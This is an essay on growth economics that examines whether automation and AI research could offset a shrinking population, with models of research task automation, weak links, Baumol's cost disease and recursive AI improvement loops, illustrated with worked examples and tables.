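Suppose that every new idea has to pass through many research tasks, one after another, each with its own staff. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If machines finish their tasks almost instantly, the time an idea takes depends only on the tasks left to people. Now let machines take over half of those, and move the researchers to the other half. People have half as many tasks to get through, and each takes half as long because twice as many researchers work on it. The same researchers therefore produce four times as many ideas. In symbols, research input becomes

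effective research = S ÷ (1 − m)²

where S is the number of human researchers and m the automated share of research tasks.

Let machines take over a fraction q of the remaining human tasks every year. Effective research per person then grows at a constant rate, which Aghion and colleagues call g_C:

g_C = q ÷ (1 − elasticity of substitution)

If the elasticity is 0.5 and q is 1 percent, g_C is 2 percent a year. At that value of q, machines take over half of the tasks that people do today in 69 years, but they never take over all of them.

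The rest follows the earlier derivation of semi-endogenous growth. Knowledge grows at a steady rate only if effective research grows as fast as A^(1−φ). Effective research grows at g_C plus the growth rate of the population, n, so in the long run

growth of knowledge = (g_C + n) ÷ (1 − φ)

If the population shrinks, n equals −η and the top of the fraction becomes g_C − η. With g_C at 2 percent, η at 0.5 percent and φ at 1/2, knowledge grows at 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or 3 percent a year, while the population dwindles towards zero. The table follows the research input in this example, with today's values set to 100 percent or 1:

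| Years from now | Population | Research tasks left to people | Researchers per remaining task | Effective research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 78% | 61% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 61% | 37% | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 37% | 14% | 2.7 | 20 |

Growth continues as long as g_C exceeds η, which seems easy to achieve. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a population decline of 0.5 percent a year, machines have to take over only a little more than 0.25 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If the tasks combine in fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero), they have to take over 0.5 percent.

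But some of this automation has already happened, and the estimates of φ don't account for it. If machines were taking over research tasks at the same pace during the decades that Bloom and colleagues measured, effective research grew by 6.3 percent a year instead of 4.3. That would mean ideas became harder to find even faster than they estimated, with φ near −3.3 instead of −2, and the formula would give growth of only 0.35 percent a year. Automation therefore raises growth much less if it continues at its past pace than if it speeds up.

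### If automation slows down or stops

The formula also assumes a steady pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues treat the pace as given because, as they acknowledge, economists know too little about what determines it. But people have to invent the machines, and a shrinking population may invent them more slowly. Suppose that q starts at 1 percent and then falls in proportion to a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. Future automation then adds up to a finite total, as ideas did in the Empty Planet, and machines never take over more than 86 percent of the tasks that people do today.

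Automation could also speed up as machines help design their successors. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in Davidson and Halperin's network model can explode even while bottlenecks remain, if automation advances fast enough.

If automation stops partway, it multiplies effective research once, after which the population decline wears the gain away. Call the multiple J. Growth in the Empty Planet equation then starts at J × g instead of g, and income approaches a ceiling of (1 + βJg/λη)^(1/β) times today's level. The next table uses φ = −2 (so β = 3), λ = 1, an elasticity of 0.5, initial growth of 1 percent and a population decline of 0.5 percent a year:

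| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Multiple of effective research, J | Years until population decline cancels the gain | Ceiling on income (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 4 | 277 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 100 | 921 | 8.4 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1,842 | 39 |

Living standards still stop rising in every row, but stopping at eight times today's level is much less gloomy than stopping at double. These ceilings are the most automation could achieve, because they assume practically unlimited machine capacity for the automated tasks.

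### When machines are the scarce input

That assumption often fails. If people get faster at their remaining tasks, machines have to get faster at theirs too, or the machine tasks become the bottleneck. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues therefore add to their growth formula the condition that capital per person must grow faster than g_C. They say that a positive φ ensures this, which is true if the population is constant.

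With a falling population, the condition is stricter. Aghion and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows from their equations. In this version of their model, people make all the goods, so output per person is proportional to knowledge. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, capital per person grows at the same rate as knowledge in the long run. The condition is therefore

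(g_C − η) ÷ (1 − φ) > g_C

Multiplying both sides by 1 − φ and cancelling g_C leaves

φ > η ÷ g_C

In the example, η ÷ g_C is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25. The condition holds at φ = 1/2, because capital per person grows by 3 percent a year and needs to grow by only 2 percent. It fails at φ = −2, the value from the aggregate US data. The growth formula would then have capital per person growing by 0.5 percent a year, which is slower than the 2 percent growth in researchers' effectiveness. Capital per person would fall behind even with a constant population.

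Once machines are scarce, research depends on how many of them the economy can afford. If machines do all the research, the stock of machines is the research input, and it is roughly proportional to output, A × N. Knowledge then grows at the rate

c × N × A^φ

This is the Empty Planet equation again, with β equal to 2 instead of 3, so even complete automation of research does not prevent the Empty Planet at φ = −2. Ideas get harder to find a little more slowly because each new idea also raises output, which buys more machines. But N is still in the equation because people produce that output, so growth stops as N vanishes. If growth starts at 1 percent and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the ceiling on income rises from 1.9 to 2.2 times today's level.

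The ceiling on income can still be high if the switch to machines greatly increases research input. A hundredfold increase would put the ceiling at 20 times today's income. But with a shrinking population, that increase happens only once.

Better machines offer a more lasting remedy. In the example with φ = −2, research machines would have to improve in quality by more than 1.5 percent a year to make up the difference between 0.5 and 2 percent. Computers have been improving far faster. When their price halves every two and a half years, a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing each year. If this continued, the tasks still done by people would again be the bottleneck, and knowledge would grow by 0.5 percent a year despite the falling population. Incomes would double about every 140 years.

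However, a laboratory also needs microscopes, reactors and buildings, which improve more slowly than chips. Better computers also come from research, so assuming that they keep improving at a fixed rate treats part of the problem as already solved.

The other way to escape is to automate the production of goods as well. If machines do a share α of goods tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, capital per person grows at 1 ÷ (1 − α) times the growth rate of knowledge. If knowledge grows at 0.5 percent, α must exceed 0.75 for capital per person to grow faster than 2 percent. Today α is about a third. When machines do all the work in both goods and research, population no longer appears in the equations.

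Philip Trammell said at the GovAI webinar that the Empty Planet result does not hold if capital can accumulate "costlessly" and do the research. But capital is not costless in an economy where people still produce most of the goods, because building a research machine uses up part of what a shrinking workforce makes.

### Simulations with essential researchers

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, are more pessimistic. They ask whether AI could offset a falling population and build three models in which AI helps human researchers but doesn't replace them.

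The most informative of the three simulations has two kinds of knowledge, general ideas and AI algorithms, and each makes researchers in the other field more productive. The simulation sets β at 3.1 for general ideas, which is the estimate for the US economy, and at 0.4 for algorithms, based on estimates for the semiconductor industry. The exponent on research input is 0.8 for both. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, general ideas eventually grow by 1.6 percent a year and algorithms by 5.2 percent.

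If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, Almeida and colleagues report the same figures with minus signs. The minus signs are misleading because nothing in their equations destroys knowledge. Their model instead implies that growth fades to zero and both kinds of knowledge approach a ceiling, as in the Empty Planet.

Growth can survive the population decline in their scenarios only when a larger stock of algorithms makes algorithms grow faster. In one example, φ is 1.4 for algorithms, higher than even Romer assumed. Growth then explodes despite the shrinking population if it starts fast enough, and otherwise dies out. Their equations imply a dividing line at which algorithms improve by about 1.7 percent a year and general knowledge grows by 0.2 percent. AI progress is much faster than that, so the main uncertainty in this scenario is whether φ for algorithms could be so high.

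Almeida and colleagues also simulate the United States to 2100, using Census Bureau projections in which population growth falls from 0.5 percent a year to slightly below zero. Their long-run formula gives annual growth in general knowledge of 0.8 percent at the start and −0.1 percent at the end, but an economy takes a long time to approach its long-run path. In the year-by-year simulation, which starts with about 40 times as much general knowledge as AI knowledge, both first grow explosively for about a decade. In 2100, general knowledge is still growing by 2.6 percent a year and AI knowledge by 9 percent. Both rates are above today's TFP growth of about 1 percent a year, so the simulation shows no stagnation this century. It supports their conclusion that a lasting growth explosion is not imminent, but it does not rule out that AI would delay the Empty Planet.

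The results of the other two models depend heavily on how AI enters the equations. In one, AI raises the exponent on the number of researchers, so each lost researcher reduces growth more, and growth collapses when the population shrinks. In the other, AI helps researchers use old knowledge. Growth starts near 15 percent and falls to almost −3 percent by 2100, because the formula multiplies population growth by about 30. Nothing in the historical record suggests an effect that strong.

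None of the three models includes capital, and all of them multiply AI's contribution by the number of human researchers. Population therefore decides the outcome largely because of these assumptions. In January 2024, Almeida and colleagues could defend this choice by calling AI with general human abilities science fiction and citing an article that said no AI had yet made a genuine theoretical discovery. Less than two years later, an OpenAI model found the proof that Charles Jones had long used as a test.

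### What AI adds when ideas arrive on schedule

Benzell and colleagues leave idea production out of their model and ask how far AI could replace missing workers. In their simulation of 17 world regions, AI raises the share of output that comes from capital. They calibrate AI's direct benefit to data from French factories, where a capital share one percentage point higher went with 0.3 percent more output from the same inputs. Each region switches to the new technology only when doing so raises its output.

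They compare three paths. If automation continues at its recent pace, capital's share of US output rises from 34 percent in 2017 to 37 percent in 2050. It reaches 44 percent in the scenario they call Accelerating AI and 60 percent in the one they call Transformative AI. With the UN's 2024 population projection, the results in trillions of 2017 dollars are:

| Scenario | World GDP, 2050 | World GDP, 2100 | US GDP, 2100 | Sub-Saharan Africa's GDP, 2100 |
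|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 322 | 768 | 111 | 30 |
| Accelerating AI | 323 | 816 | 136 | 27 |
| Transformative AI | 328 | 942 | 238 | 23 |

Transformative AI more than doubles American output in 2100 but adds only 23 percent to world output, raising average world growth between 2017 and 2100 from 2.3 to 2.5 percent a year. The world gain is small partly because capital is scarce. American firms demand so much of it that the worldwide return on capital reaches 7.4 percent in 2050, compared with 2.8 percent at the recent pace of automation. Investment leaves regions with cheap labour, and sub-Saharan Africa, which never adopts the new technology, ends up poorer than it would have been without transformative AI.

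Transformative AI adds 23 percent to world output in the smaller, older world of the UN's 2024 projection, compared with 16 percent under the 2017 projection, which has more workers. It also more than makes up for the lost population. In 2100, the smaller world with Transformative AI produces 942 trillion dollars, while the larger one with automation at its recent pace produces 852 trillion. A shortage of workers also brings automation forward slightly, with China adopting the most advanced technology in 2042 instead of 2044.

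When Benzell and colleagues assume 0.5 fewer births per woman, world output in 2100 is 32 percent lower, but output per person hardly changes because their model fixes productivity growth in advance. The simulation is therefore evidence that AI could fill vacant jobs, but it cannot show whether AI would supply the ideas that raise productivity.

### Whether AI will come soon enough

At the GovAI webinar in 2020, Rachael Ngai, an economist at the London School of Economics, discussed the two papers and asked whether machines could replace human researchers before the world's population stopped growing. The UN then expected growth to reach zero in about 80 years.

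Ngai doubted it. She said that improving AI still took a great many people, and that the number of published papers on AI had risen by 300 percent in a decade. She also described a test in which software had to recognise what people in videos were doing. It easily identified Zumba dancing, but its precision in recognising coffee drinking was below 10 percent and had barely improved in ten years. She hoped fertility would recover before AI matured or at the same time, perhaps because families could pay others to do more of their housework.

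Her evidence about AI soon became outdated. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to use their models to develop the next ones. If that works, improving AI will take fewer and fewer people.

Ngai's question still has a useful general answer. Suppose that an AI able to take over research and production is X years of work away for a population of today's size. If the population shrinks by η a year and λ is 1, the same work takes

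−ln(1 − ηX) ÷ η

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If X is 1 ÷ η or more, people never finish, because a shrinking population will not live enough person-years to do the work.

| Work remaining, in years at today's population | Time needed, population falling 0.5% a year | Time needed, population falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 years | 22 years |
| 50 | 58 years | 69 years |
| 90 | 120 years | 230 years |
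| 100 | 139 years | never |
| 200 | never | never |

If AI is two decades away, a declining population hardly delays it. The decline prevents AI only if the remaining work would take today's population a century or two. Trammell thought slightly higher fertility or research funding might get the world "over the AI threshold". That increase would therefore determine whether AI is developed only if the threshold were near the limit of what a shrinking population could achieve.

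The table is also too pessimistic about the next few decades, because it starts the decline now. The UN expects the world population to keep growing until the 2080s. Even if it peaks in 2056, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project, and then falls by 1 percent a year, it won't halve until about 2125. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Almeida and colleagues quote, expects a peak in about thirty years. He argues that the world economy can keep growing exponentially if cheap human-level AI arrives "before this fall gets too deep".

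On current trends, the world might still have about as many people as it does now even if AI took fifty years to match a researcher like Charles Jones, instead of the ten or fewer he has wondered about. The timing of AI therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than the conditions derived above. AI could arrive early and living standards could still have a ceiling, if ideas keep getting harder to find and people still have to make most of the goods.

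## Weak links: why growth may rise only slowly

Even if machines take over most production and research, the tasks people still do could keep growth slow for decades. Economists call an essential task that improves slowly a weak link, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest part. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts how Michael Kremer built a well-known model of this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because these rubber seals turned brittle in the cold and leaked, although nearly everything else on it worked.

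Tasks are weak links in this sense only if the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, so that no amount of machine work can make up for a shortage of human work.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose an economy produces software and everything else, and spends 2 percent of its income on software, which is about the American figure. If the elasticity is 0.5 and today's quantities all equal 1, total output follows from

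1 ÷ output = 0.02 ÷ software + 0.98 ÷ everything else

Now let software multiply while everything else stays the same:

| Quantity of software | Total output | Software's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.010 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.018 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1.020 | 0.02% |
| Unlimited | 1.020 | 0% |

Half of the possible gain comes from the first doubling of software. As software becomes abundant, its price falls faster than its quantity rises, so people spend less of their income on it, and further improvements affect an ever smaller part of the economy.

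Jones and Tonetti derive the general result. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, unlimited output of those tasks multiplies GDP by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so when the share is small, the percentage gain is about equal to the share. The formula also applies to a much larger case, in which AI does all cognitive work without limit. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks.

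| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, partly because of the history of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American business has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which are nearly always below 1. In their model, the elasticity between tasks can be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labour. This evidence makes a value below 1 likely,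 but the second table shows that the difference between 0.3 and 0.75 matters a great deal.

The formula also holds the output of all other tasks constant, as if the office workers AI displaces stayed at home. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double, and at an elasticity of 0.3 GDP would rise by nearly half instead of 19 percent. Even a 19 percent gain would be large if it came quickly. Spread over ten years, it would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, almost doubling the American rate, and then the boost would end.

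### Baumol's cost disease and steady growth

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere. Activities that improve slowly therefore become more expensive relative to everything else and take up a growing share of spending. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease, slows the growth of the whole economy.

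To see how strong the effect can be, divide spending equally between machine tasks that improve by 5 percent a year and human tasks that improve by 0.5 percent, with an elasticity of 0.5:

| Years from now | Machine tasks' share of spending | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 29% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

The machines never stop improving, but growth falls towards the rate at which people improve.

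American growth has not slowed in this way over 150 years, probably because machines kept taking over new tasks. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income stays well below 100 percent even though machines eventually do nearly all tasks. Each newly automated task raises capital's share, but the growing abundance of machine work lowers it.

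A numerical example with their equations shows how much the last few tasks matter. Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the elasticity is 0.5, and the population is constant. The economy invests 20 percent of its output, machines wear out at 5 percent a year, and if machines did everything, each would produce output equal to its own value every year. In the long run, output grows by 2 percent a year and capital receives 35 percent of income, about the same as today. After 300 years, people do only 5 percent of the tasks they started with, and growth is still 2 percent. If machines then took over that last 5 percent, growth would jump to 15 percent a year.

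### How much past growth came from automation

Aghion and colleagues had to assume a pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti try to measure it, and in their March 2026 draft they use the result to explain past American growth.

Their model divides production into tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Within each task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and the productivity of each can rise at its own rate. A better computer makes capital more productive in the tasks computers do, but it doesn't make people better at tasks they do without one. Their wages may still rise because their work has become scarcer relative to the machines' work.

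A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

It is hard to measure how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement".

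The growth accounting then takes three steps:

1. Labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income, rose by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023.
2. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them. At an elasticity of 0.3, this accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 points, which leaves about −0.1 for people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity combined.
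3. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so better machines must have supplied about 1.3 points. Since capital received only 35 percent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

The gap is at least 3 points in every sector Jones and Tonetti study, and 9.5 points in the computer industry. These figures are lower bounds if the tasks that machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

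The share of past growth that came from automation depends on how its contribution is defined. If only the moment when a task switches from people to machines counts, the share is zero. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider a scenario in which machines kept improving after 1950 but took over no further tasks. Private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. If machines had instead stopped taking over tasks in 1987, car making, retail and software would each have lost at least half of their growth over the next thirty years, and the computer industry a fifth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts the overall share at around half.

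These results depend heavily on the ChatGPT estimate. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as it suggests, the gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the lower bound in software would turn negative. The importance of spreading machines to new tasks depends less on the estimate. In the January 2026 slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which used an elasticity of 0.5, freezing automation in 1950 still eliminated 45 percent of TFP growth when the pace of automation was halved.

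### Two simulated futures

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Research uses a constant share of output, and its discoveries improve machines much more than people. Jones and Tonetti call the resulting loop between automation and research a flywheel.

They simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Each has three versions, depending on whether machines eventually do every task, leave 3 percent to people forever, or leave people a share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The March draft gives these results:

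| | AI continues the past | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | explosion, but only after 2100 | infinite income by about 2060 |
| If people's share shrinks towards zero | growth slowly approaches 19% a year | infinite income by about 2060 |
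| If 3% of tasks always need people | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

In the slow future, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The three versions look the same for the next 75 years, although one ends in an explosion and another in near-stagnation.

The estimates have changed with each draft. In January, with a single set of simulations, the gain was 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. Growth is faster in the versions Jones presented in May than in those from March. It climbs gradually from 2 to 3 percent in the slow future, while in the fast future, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", it starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 13 percent by 2040. In all the versions, growth still accelerates over decades rather than years.

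Growth can explode only if the loop gain exceeds 1. In the March draft, the loop gain is 0.95 in the slow future and 2.06 in the fast one, so only the fast one explodes while people keep a shrinking share of tasks. But if machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7, the slow future's loop gain rises to about 1.1, by Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula. Their data therefore can't show whether the economy is on a path to an explosion.

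Even a loop gain well above 1 can take a long time to produce a singularity. With the January slides' gain of 1.4 and initial growth of 1.4 percent a year, the formula for the date of a singularity gives 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.014), or about 178 years.

The slow future also depends on population growth, which Jones and Tonetti assume continues at 1 percent a year forever. The long-run growth rate of 19 percent is proportional to that number. If the population instead shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, their equations again lead to the Empty Planet, with living standards leveling off at roughly a hundred times today's level, compared with 1.9 times in the version without machines. Escaping this ceiling would require a loop gain above about 1.2. Population decline can therefore end growth if the flywheel is not strong enough, whereas weak links delay it.

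### Jones's case for a slow transformation

Charles Jones bases his essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* on this model. He argues that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and yet take decades to change growth much. People now have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as the best computers of the early 1970s had, but they are not 100 million times more productive. For growth to accelerate strongly, machines would have to take over the vast majority of weak links, and the large gains come at the end of that process.

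Jones uses self-driving cars to show how long the last part can take. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. Even so, he said in his May talk that he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Weak links may also mean that AI causes harm before it brings the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

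He cautions that his perspective "is inherently speculative and will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions" (quoted in Kling 2026, *AI Links, 8/21/2026*).

### Is the past a guide to the pace of automation?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed experts and found that most of their disagreement is about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast the technology will improve. The two most detailed critiques of Jones and Tonetti disagree with them on both questions.

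The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation, mainly because the blogger thinks robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems whose learning carries over between tasks. The blogger cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and predicts that this trend will extend to physical work.

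Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises the related objection that AI may change some parameters that the January draft's model treats as fixed. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, φ rises, and if it helps them choose better experiments, λ may rise too.

Jones and Tonetti can answer that their fast future already allows for a sharp break with the past. They added this scenario after Coey wrote, and in it every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers do. But it keeps λ and φ at their old values, so it addresses only part of Coey's objection.

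The weaker step in the blogger's argument is extending it from work on screens to physical work. A new model can reach millions of users in a day, whereas factories have to build robots one at a time and customers have to install them. Adapting AI to each task also costs money. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this as a fixed cost, such as training or fine-tuning a model, which pays off only if firms perform the task often enough. People could therefore keep doing many small tasks that machines are able to do, and a shrinking economy would have more such tasks. A robot that learned new jobs as easily as a person does would remove most of this cost, so the argument depends on whether such robots arrive around 2030. If they do, the average pace of automation since 1950 is a poor guide to its future pace.

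### Does the elasticity still matter?

Bayesian Investor is partly right that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. Machines can strengthen some of those links, for example by building power stations, whereas nobody can manufacture more workers. Such links need not restrict growth to the 0.5 percent a year at which people improve. But energy, land and raw materials can still limit output, and the blogger expects energy to do so after 2030. With an elasticity below 1, a shortage of electricity would hold back an economy of robots however clever they were.

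Coey proposes three changes to the model that would weaken the bottlenecks:

- **Research aimed at weak links.** In the model, a single stock of ideas improves all machines together. Coey expects firms to concentrate on the tasks that hold them back, because a solution there is worth the most. But firms had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, and machines still took over less than 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year. AI would have to make those tasks easier to automate, and not only more profitable.
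- **Digital workers.** Coey suggests counting AI agents as a third input beside capital and labour, with a stock that grows through investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an agent that can do a task already counts as capital, so the new category adds little unless agents multiply or improve faster than other machines.
- **People and machines working on the same task.** If AI makes a nurse or an electrician better at the job without replacing them, human tasks would improve faster.

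The third change is the most damaging to the pessimistic version of the model. Jones and Tonetti base their figure of 0.5 percent for human improvement on what they call introspection and on their finding that people have improved very little since 1950. They could reply that a nurse with an AI assistant performs two tasks, one of which a machine has taken over, and that the task left to the nurse is still a weak link. But if AI coaching raised people's own productivity by 2 percent a year, growth could continue at 2 percent even if some tasks always needed people.

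Coey also notes that the model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve themselves. In models with this feedback, bottlenecks limit growth much less.

### Rebuilding the economy around machines

Every task on Jones and Tonetti's lists had to exist in 1950 and still exist today. Firms can also change which tasks they need. The *‘tech economics’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website argues that existing companies are built around people and have to redesign themselves before they gain much from automation. A new company that starts with machines could avoid some weak links. For example, an office of AI agents needs no payroll department for them and far fewer meetings.

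Such redesigns have taken a long time. Early users of electricity often replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. The economic historian Paul David called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart's 2026 testimony to the US Senate's banking committee). The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but the new kind of factory spread widely only during and after the First World War.

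This history explains why AI could have little effect for years and then a sudden one, once new companies displace old ones. The measured pace of automation since 1950 already includes the time firms took to reorganise around computers. AI would therefore speed up automation only if it made reorganising faster, for instance by planning new processes and writing the software for them.

The Bayesian Investor blogger makes a more radical version of the argument. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. The blogger says that growth may not require all of these tasks. Building more robots, for example, doesn't require anyone to run a kindergarten. The blogger expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at the tasks that growth does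 require.

An economy of robots that build robots could expand very fast, but its effect on living standards would be smaller. If people want care and teaching from other people, they will spend a growing share of their income on these services as manufactured goods become cheap, and real incomes will grow more slowly than the number of robots. The machine sector could still do research, so it might keep producing ideas after the human population begins to shrink.

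### What current data can show

Taken literally, the fast simulation has growth of 4.2 percent a year from the start, about twice the long-run American average, so the change should show up early in national statistics. In the slow simulation, the change would be almost invisible for years. Income per person in 2040 is only about 3 percent above the old trend, a difference that a single recession could hide.

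AI could still have a large effect later even if little shows up at first. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technologies showed up in economic data years or decades later, after businesses had adapted. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* concludes that AI is too new, and its effects too hard to measure, for anyone to be certain yet of an economy-wide effect.

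Software development illustrates weak links, because AI is already very good at part of the work. In his May slides, Jones notes that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. But someone still has to decide what to build, test the software and persuade people to use it.

The weak-link formula shows how much these other tasks could matter. Suppose coding makes up 40 percent of the cost of a software release and the elasticity is 0.5. Tripling the amount of coding then yields only 36 percent more releases, and even unlimited coding yields only 67 percent more.

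Today's data can't show how long people will go on doing those other tasks. GDP can't show it soon either, because in Jones and Tonetti's slow future, GDP looks much the same until about 2100 whether the economy is heading for an explosion or near-stagnation. Data from individual industries can show more. If software releases rose as fast as the amount of code, it would suggest that machines were taking over the testing and planning too.

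## Can faster AI research overcome the bottlenecks?

Jones and Tonetti treat research as one activity with one stock of ideas. Several economists now give AI research a separate equation, because AI software has improved far faster than the rest of the economy and AI systems already do part of the work that improves them. They usually measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which triples when developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adopts an estimate that efficiency has tripled about once a year. These economists mainly ask whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed.

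### Research sectors that speed one another up

Davidson and Halperin, with Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, divide research into sectors, such as software and computer chips. Each sector has its own idea production function, and discoveries in one can speed up research in another. For example, better software gives chip designers more capable AI assistants, and better chips let more copies of the software run.

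Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software allows enough extra research to improve software by another 0.8 percent and chips by 0.3 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips likewise improves chips by another 0.8 percent and software by 0.3 percent. In either sector alone, the gains would shrink toward zero, from 0.8 percent to 0.64 to 0.51. But if both improve by 1 percent, each gains 0.8 percent from its own progress and 0.3 percent from the other's. The gains then rise from 1.1 percent to 1.21 to 1.33, and growth explodes.

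With more sectors, the same calculation uses a matrix that lists each sector's effect on every other. Its dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which gains eventually multiply from one round to the next, which is 1.1 in the example. Growth explodes when this factor exceeds 1. With one research sector and one stock of machines, the condition reduces to the one Aghion and colleagues derived.

The matrix can also include an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and higher output pays for more chips, data and laboratories. An explosion is therefore possible even if neither the technological loop nor the economic one is strong enough alone. The research organisation Forethought put the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements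 rather than estimates from data, and they appeared in an essay based on mathematical work that Halperin and Houlden had not yet published. The two chip loops have better odds than software but are slower, because they require building factories.

In a simple simulation calibrated to recent AI progress, Davidson and Halperin automate all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. Output reaches a singularity within six years. This happens so soon mainly because AI is already improving quickly at the start. Under the singularity formula given earlier, a technology that triples every year reaches a singularity nearly 80 times as quickly as one that has the same loop gain but improves by 1.4 percent a year.

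The 5 percent figure should be treated with more caution because the effect of automating that share of research tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the elasticity is 1, machines doing 5 percent of the tasks can increase the amount of research without limit, though a millionfold increase in machine work only doubles it. If the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited machine work on those tasks increases the amount of research by at most 11 percent. The six-year result still holds despite such bottlenecks if machines keep taking over new tasks fast enough.

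### Returns to software research

Whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns. Economists measure this by the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so progress accelerates when the return is above 1. For ideas in the whole economy, the return is λ ÷ (1 − φ), or about a third using Jones's numbers.

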